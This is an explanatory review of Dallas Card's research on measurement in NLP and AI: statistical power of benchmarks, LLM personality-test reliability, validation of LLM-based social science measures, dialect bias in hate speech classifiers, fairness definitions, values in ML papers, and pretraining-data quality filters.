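On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 percent of the claims of record performance they collected had adequate statistical power. They suggested enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or retiring them. Most papers didn't release their models' answers, so these figures rely on statistical predictions of how often models would disagree. But power on WNLI and MRPC is low enough that it would still fall short even if those predictions were off by a fair amount.

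Machine translation researchers often use BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. A typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about a 75 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 1 BLEU point. That estimate comes from four comparisons, all of English-to-German translation.

Experiments with human raters were even weaker. Among 117 comparisons in papers from EMNLP 2019, 69 percent used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three ratings per item. In simulations with a typical amount of variation among raters and items, an experiment with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. In about a third of the comparisons, the paper didn't report how many ratings each item received.

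Guides to evaluation now cite the 2020 paper. One of them, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), recommends analyzing statistical power before running a test. But according to Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, the dominant practice is still to report a single accuracy number per model, with no significance test. Chandrahas reanalyzed a public ranking of nine LLMs on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. The analysis corrected for multiple comparisons, because nine models make 36 pairs, and at the 5 percent level one or two differences would look significant by chance alone. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, developed a way to compare any number of models at once.

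Other recent work suggests that researchers also underestimate the noise in their results. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many test items a gap of the observed size would require. It avoids computing power from a finished experiment's own result and treating that power as evidence about the result, a mistake Card and colleagues also warned against.

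### Faulty instruments

A larger test doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing, and Card has studied several tools with this problem, according to abstracts in the ACL Anthology. In 2022, Kaitlyn Zhou, Kawin Ethayarajh, Card and Jurafsky studied cosine similarity, a standard way to compare words using the numbers a language model assigns to them. They found that it underestimated how similar frequent words are to other words, and even to other instances of the same word, compared with human judgments. A researcher comparing common and rare words could mistake this error for a difference in meaning.

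The same year, Junshen Chen, Card and Jurafsky studied ready-made classifiers, which social scientists often apply to kinds of text absent from their training data. They developed two simple techniques that improve accuracy on such text without requiring the classifier's makers to share their data. In 2025, Litterer, Jurgens and Card reviewed research on linguistic coordination, the tendency of people in conversation to start talking alike. Researchers had measured it so inconsistently that replications called some influential findings into question.

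### Giving personality tests to language models

When LLMs became popular, researchers began giving them questionnaires designed for people and reporting the models' personalities or values. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023), Shu, Zhang and colleagues, including Card, Dunagan and Jurgens, tested whether the answers were stable enough to be meaningful. They collected 693 questions from 39 questionnaires, put them in a common yes-or-no format and gave them to 17 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

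Some models did not reliably give usable answers. Adding a single space at the end of the prompt cut one model's rate of usable answers from 100 percent to zero. The team then tested the 15 models that could usually answer by reversing the meaning of each statement. Someone who agrees that they enjoy parties, for example, should disagree that they don't. Ten of the 15 models did about as well as chance, or worse. This test reveals more than swapping the order of "yes" and "no", which a model can pass perfectly by always answering "yes". Only FLAN-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at least 0.6 on all four of the team's consistency measures, a threshold the team chose by inspection. Telling a model to answer as "a normal person", or as someone with a particular personality, made its answers to reversed statements less consistent on average.

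The open models had at most 13 billion parameters, and these failure rates don't apply to current systems. The method is still useful, but it lacks a human comparison. Shu and colleagues assumed that a person would give the same answer however the question was phrased, but survey researchers know that people's answers also change with wording.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes other studies with mixed results. In one, an anxiety questionnaire was acceptably reliable for six of 12 models. In another, a personality test was both reliable and valid for eight of 18 models. Few studies check both reliability and validity. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as stand-ins for survey respondents, had a large enough sample to detect the effect of changing a simulated person's education but not the smaller effect of changing their gender.

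### LLMs as measuring instruments in social science

A measurement can be consistent and still be wrong. Validity is the degree to which it captures the concept it is meant to measure. When that concept is abstract, like ideology or sentiment, social scientists call this construct validity. Researchers can't observe ideology directly, so they need several kinds of evidence to argue that a measure of it is valid.

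*Validating LLMs in social science*, a July 2026 preprint by Desai, Card and Jacobs, examined how well researchers make that case when they prompt an LLM to produce the measurements. The team collected 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals. A keyword search narrowed these to 246, and two people screened them, leaving 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. The LLM labeled or coded data in 47 tasks and simulated survey participants in the other three. Most of the measurements were central to their papers' claims.

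The first problem was a lack of definitions. In 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept with only a word or short phrase. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was offensive without explaining what counts as offensive. Only four tasks had a prompt with a detailed definition that covered what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues don't insist on putting the definition in the prompt, since Halterman and Keith have found that long definitions sometimes make an LLM less accurate. But without a definition somewhere, the researchers have no standard for judging the output, and what they are studying in effect depends on how the model interprets the concept.

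Reporting was also incomplete. Of the 27 papers, 22 gave the prompt, but only four explained how the researchers turned the model's written reply into a number or category. Ten explained how they handled unusable answers or refusals. If a model refuses mainly on sensitive topics, dropping those texts can bias the later analysis.

For eight tasks, the researchers reported no validation, and five of those were used in the paper's main analysis. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had only one kind of check, usually for convergent validity, which means agreement with another accepted measure of the same concept, such as human labels. Researchers checked convergent validity in 38 or 39 tasks (the paper's chart and text differ by one).

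Desai and colleagues explain the alternatives with an imaginary study in which an LLM reads survey answers and rates how safe people feel in their neighborhoods. To test convergent validity, the study's researchers would compare the LLM's ratings with their own. To test discriminant validity, they would give it complaints unrelated to safety, to see whether it is detecting general unhappiness instead of safety. Content validity means that the ratings cover the whole definition of safety, including both traffic and crime if the definition does. The researchers could also test whether the ratings rise with social cohesion, as theory predicts (hypothesis validity), or with the presence of working street lamps (predictive validity). Face validity requires only that the results look plausible.

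Comparing a model's output with human labels is a sensible first test, but its value depends on the quality of the labels. Researchers in one study checked 50 of 68,000 posts. If a category made up 2 percent of the posts, that sample would contain about one example. For eight tasks, the standard for comparison was an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which scores text using word lists. In six of those cases, nobody had checked the tool on that task. Percent agreement can also make a model look better than it is. If 95 percent of posts are harmless, a model that labels every post harmless will match the human labels 95 percent of the time. Desai and colleagues recommend measures that correct for chance, like the alpha Card used in his framing and immigration studies.

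They also worry that researchers who only compare new measurements with old ones will repeat past mistakes. And they argue that a vague definition is more dangerous with an LLM than with human annotators, who may share training and can discuss hard cases, whereas nobody can trace a model's reading of a word to a particular school of thought. This is partly right, but human annotators don't always share an understanding either. For example, the assistants who labeled tone in Card's immigration study agreed only moderately. In both cases, researchers should label some of the data themselves, discuss their disagreements and write down what they decide. The team wants journals to require the definition, prompt, model version and validation evidence, much as journals expect survey researchers to report their questions and sampling.

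Thirteen of the 27 papers came from the journal *PNAS*, and a single paper contributed as many as ten tasks, so a few research teams can shift the totals. The counts may also miss checks that researchers ran but didn't report. The number of kinds of validation is only a rough guide to quality, because one careful comparison with trained annotators can be worth more than three quick checks. Two people each coded about half of the papers. The lead coder reviewed the other's work, but they did not code the same papers independently, so the study lacks the kind of agreement score it recommends.

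## What has Card found and argued about bias, fairness and values?

Researchers often check a classifier against human labels, so a bias that the annotators share can go unnoticed. In 2019 Card helped document one such bias in hate speech labels. His later work in this area deals with things that are harder to measure, such as what makes a decision fair and whose writing should train a language model.

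### Dialect and hate speech

Social media companies use classifiers to find abusive posts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied how such classifiers score posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. They gave examples from Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company that scores text for toxicity. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent and an AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless. The paper was nominated for best short paper at that year's ACL conference.

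Twitter users don't usually state their race on their accounts, so the team estimated dialect instead. They used a model that Blodgett and colleagues had trained in 2016 on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. It gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE and the probability that it is in "white-aligned" English.

The team applied this model to two widely used datasets. One has about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other has about 100,000 labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the smaller set and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the larger one.

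Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the first classifier wrongly marked 46 percent of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9 percent of tweets in white-aligned English. For the "abusive" label in the larger dataset, the figures were 26 and 4.5 percent. Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem, since the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94 percent) than on white-aligned ones (88 percent). Its accuracy was higher on AAE tweets because annotators had labeled the great majority of them offensive.

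On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive or abusive as white-aligned ones. Because the dialect model could be wrong, the team also used 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey. On those tweets, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Both comparisons depend on the assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The false positive rates don't depend on that assumption, but they do depend on the annotators' labels being correct.

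To test the labels, the team asked paid workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, workers in the first group answered "yes" 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent in the dialect group and 30 percent in the race group. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only the information about race made a significant difference.

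About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the speaker, but it can't show which labels are right.

The bias itself is well supported. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found it in all five Twitter datasets they tested. Davidson and Weber had helped create one of the two datasets in Sap and colleagues' study, so they were also criticizing their own work. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2022 study by Sap and others found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

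Telling annotators the dialect is harder to recommend as a general remedy. According to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, researchers dispute whether anyone can reliably recognize dialect from written text, and a tool that estimates the dialect of users' posts can become a proxy for their race.

The 2019 error rates also come from small neural networks, so they shouldn't be used as estimates for current LLMs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) still supports its account of dialect bias with studies from 2018 to 2022. Those studies are a good reason to test current moderation systems, but they can't show how much of the gap remains.

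### Why a fairness test may not be enough

Sap and colleagues pointed out that the unequal false positive rates violated "equality of opportunity", one of several mathematical definitions of fairness. A year later, in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020), Card and Smith argued that a system could satisfy such a definition and still do harm.

Consequentialism is the view that, roughly speaking, only outcomes matter morally. Card and Smith wrote one version of it as a formula. The best action is the one that maximizes:

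sum over *t* from 0 onward of γᵗ × (expected value of the state of the world at time *t* + 1)

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future outcomes count. At 0, only the immediate result counts, and at 1, all future moments count equally. People can disagree about γ, the value of an outcome and how likely it is. Some consequentialists apply the same reasoning to general rules instead of single actions.

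Card and Smith used bank loans as their main example, with age as the protected characteristic. Some definitions of fairness restrict how the bank decides, for example by requiring it to ignore age, treat similar applicants similarly, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Other definitions compare results. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of older and younger applicants. Equality of opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Equal calibration requires the predicted chances of repayment to be equally accurate for both groups.

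These definitions can conflict. Suppose that 80 of 100 older applicants and 40 of 100 younger ones would repay. A bank with perfect foresight would approve those 120 people, which satisfies equality of opportunity but not demographic parity. If it approved 60 from each group to achieve parity, it would lend to at least 20 younger people who wouldn't repay and refuse at least 20 older people who would.

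Card and Smith object that neither set of approval rates measures how the loans affect people's lives. A loan may pay for an education or ruin the borrower. Definitions based on results cover only the applicants, not their families or communities. They include only the immediate result, which amounts to setting γ to 0, and they treat a single statistic as the only thing of moral value. Definitions that restrict the decision process don't include results at all. A consequentialist would consider all of these effects, along with the option of not using an automated system.

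Much of the paper discusses the difficulties with consequentialism. Nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's well-being with another's. Adding up well-being treats an equal society and a very unequal one as equally good if their totals match. Philosophers who claimed to know what was best for others have sometimes failed to see the harms of colonialism. Predictions become less reliable the further they extend into the future. The theory may also require people to give away nearly everything they own. Card and Smith conclude that promoting any one measure of value as correct is "fundamentally a political act".

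Card and Smith are also wary of using experiments to resolve uncertainty. A bank could grant some loans at random to learn who repays, but borrowers who couldn't afford the loans would be harmed. Randomized trials work well in medicine because people broadly agree on the goal, results tend to carry over to other patients, and participants have established protections. Card and Smith doubt that the same reasoning extends to complex social problems.

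Defenders of fairness definitions can cite these difficulties in their favor. A regulator can compare approval rates using a bank's records, but nobody can calculate the full consequences of a lending policy. A simple, enforceable rule may therefore do more good than trying to forecast every effect, which is close to the argument for judging rules instead of single actions. Card and Smith acknowledge that the focus on manageable, short-term measures is understandable, and that some definitions may have been designed with wider benefits in mind. A defender could also argue that a bank owes its applicants equal treatment whatever the results. Card and Smith allow for that view, since they present consequentialism as one perspective among several.

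They nevertheless call the existing proposals "fatally flawed", which is stronger than their argument supports. They show that passing a fairness test is not enough to make a system ethical, but failing one can still be informative. The gap in false positives between dialects was worth finding, even though closing it would not settle whether a platform should remove posts automatically.

### What machine learning researchers value

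One reason common definitions of fairness leave out so much may be what the field rewards. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* by reading 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences. Card was one of six authors, who contributed equally. The study received a distinguished paper award at the FAccT conference, whose steering committee he later joined.

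The team chose the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and read each one's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion. They defined a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, read ten papers together, and added values as they found them. They then annotated all 100 papers sentence by sentence, covering more than 3,500 sentences. They also rated how well each paper connected its project to a social need, noted whether it discussed possible harm, and recorded the authors' employers and funders.

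They found 59 values. Performance was the most common, appearing in 96 percent of papers, followed by generalization (89 percent), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

Sixty-eight percent of the papers did not mention any social need, 17 percent named one without explaining how the work related to it, 11 percent gave some explanation, and 4 percent gave a rigorous one. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned possible harm, and one of those discussed it. Papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images did not mention any. The share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19.

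The counts for social need and harm are fairly reliable. Pairs of annotators checked 40 percent of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.60 for social need and 0.79 for harm. Agreement was only 0.45 for the values in each paper, so small differences in the ranking of values don't mean much.

A paper may not reveal its authors' values. Authors write to persuade reviewers, and a researcher who cares a great deal about justice may still leave it out of a mathematical proof. Birhane and colleagues largely accept this, and they chose these conferences partly because papers there show what authors think the community wants. The study is therefore better evidence about the field's norms than about what its members privately believe. Those norms have also changed since 2019, as NeurIPS later required authors to discuss the broader impacts of their work.

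The sample doesn't represent ordinary papers either, and Birhane and colleagues did not intend it to. An earlier automated count had found corporate authors on 30 to 35 percent of all papers at the two conferences in 2019, well below the share among the most cited papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses automated labeling to extend the approach to more of computer science. Birhane and colleagues had found that the simpler automated methods they tried missed subtle values.

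Their most ambitious claim is that researchers define the leading values in ways that concentrate power. For example, only 15 percent of the papers that valued efficiency also valued using few resources. Many presented efficiency as a way to build larger models or use more data, which helps organizations that already have the most computing power. This is plausible, but an efficient method can also help a small laboratory. To find out who gained more, researchers would have to track how people used these methods after publication.

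### Whose writing counts as high quality?

Decisions about data involve values too. An LLM's pretraining data, the text it learns from before anyone adapts it to particular uses, comes largely from the web, where much of the text is spam, computer code or repeated boilerplate. Developers remove such material with "quality filters". In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues studied the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

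The filter is a classifier that learns to tell trusted sources from ordinary web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They used Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages recommended by Reddit users as examples of good text, and contrasted these with a random sample of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Their version scores a new text by how likely it is to belong with the trusted sources, and it classified 92 percent of its test data correctly.

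The team then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers cover similar subjects all over the country, and the team could match each school to public data about its area. For 968 schools they estimated how much each characteristic mattered with the others held constant. On a 100-point scale, the average score rose by one point with each of the following:

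- a 14-point increase in the percentage of the county's population living in urban areas
- a 17-point increase in the percentage of local adults with a college degree
- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students

Articles from public schools scored 1.5 points higher than those from private schools. Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, one school might be in a fully rural county where 20 percent of adults have degrees, and another in a fully urban county where 60 percent do. If the urban school also has four times as many students and nearby homes cost four times as much, the estimates imply a gap of about 12.5 points.

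Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised the score by 9.

The filter's scores did not closely match other measures of quality. It rated articles from unreliable news outlets about as highly as those from reliable ones, and it scored fan fiction higher than Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama. In English proficiency exams, essays about misleading advertisements scored nearly 70 points higher than essays about traveling in a group. The examiners' grades were only weakly related to the filter's scores. In effect, the filter measures how closely a text resembles its trusted sources. Gururangan and colleagues say that treating any collection as the standard of quality implies a "language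 ideology", meaning often unspoken beliefs about which language is better.

School and neighborhood characteristics explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and the schools were not a random sample. The team tested a reconstruction of OpenAI's filter, so they did not observe which texts OpenAI removed. They also did not train a language model to see whether the filter's selection of texts changed the model's behavior.

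Later research makes such effects more plausible. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024) found in experiments with 28 models that filtering for quality and toxicity involves a trade-off between scores on standard tests and the risk of toxic output. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* found that small differences in filtering leave traces that a classifier can detect in text written by the resulting models.

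### Pretraining data as an archive

In *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (2024), Desai, Pasquetto, Jacobs and Card argue that filtering matters for more than a model's behavior. They compare the people who build pretraining datasets to archivists, whose choices about which documents to keep influence what later generations can know. Archivists call this judgment "appraisal" and expect to document their reasons for it.

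Dataset builders make similar judgments but explain them much less. The creators of C4, a popular dataset, removed every web page that contained any word on a list of "bad words". Later researchers found that the filter missed much harmful language but removed a disproportionate amount of text that mentioned sexual minorities or used African American English. Sap and colleagues had found the same kind of error in hate speech classifiers, but in C4 it determined which texts a model would learn from.

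Desai and colleagues also question common approaches to privacy. Developers often delete email addresses and repeated passages, but information that is harmless in one setting can be damaging in another. Mistakes are hard to undo once a dataset has spread. For example, academics assembled BookCorpus, a set of self-published novels, for research on matching sentences, and Google later used it to train BERT. Critics then found probable copyright violations. The original team no longer distributes BookCorpus, but copies remain available.

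Desai and colleagues recommend recording why text went in or stayed out, building search tools so that outsiders can inspect a dataset, and consulting the communities whose writing it contains. They base their argument on an analogy with archives, which they acknowledge is imperfect, and did not run an experiment. People who build pretraining datasets mainly want better models, and they usually strip away the context that archivists try to preserve. Documentation is the most practical recommendation, because a company can explain its choices even when it can't release the data. Consulting communities about trillions of words is much harder, so Desai and colleagues suggest asking them to help set the criteria for filtering, or combining models trained on smaller datasets.

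### Card and the AI safety debate

Most of this work concerns harm that existing systems can do to particular groups of people. Debates about AI safety often focus on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and existential risk (the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). Card does not state a view on either on his homepage or in these papers, and his choice of research topics is not evidence of one. He lists occasional appearances on the podcast *The Reality Check*, including episodes on biased algorithms and deep learning.

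Card co-wrote the 2021 Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* with Bommasani, Hudson and dozens of others. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Card's homepage lists the report but doesn't indicate which part he worked on, and with so many co-authors, he doesn't necessarily endorse everything in it.

The 2020 paper with Smith is a better guide to Card's thinking, since only two people wrote it, and it touches on safety in two places. Card and Smith cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, for examples of systems that go wrong because someone specified their goals badly. They also discuss what the present owes the future, noting that future lives may deserve as much weight as present ones and that people not yet born can't speak for their interests. But because distant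 consequences are hard to predict, they want "a high standard" for any policy that imposes a definite burden now for a possible gain later. They were setting out what follows from consequentialism, and did not apply the point to extinction or advanced AI.
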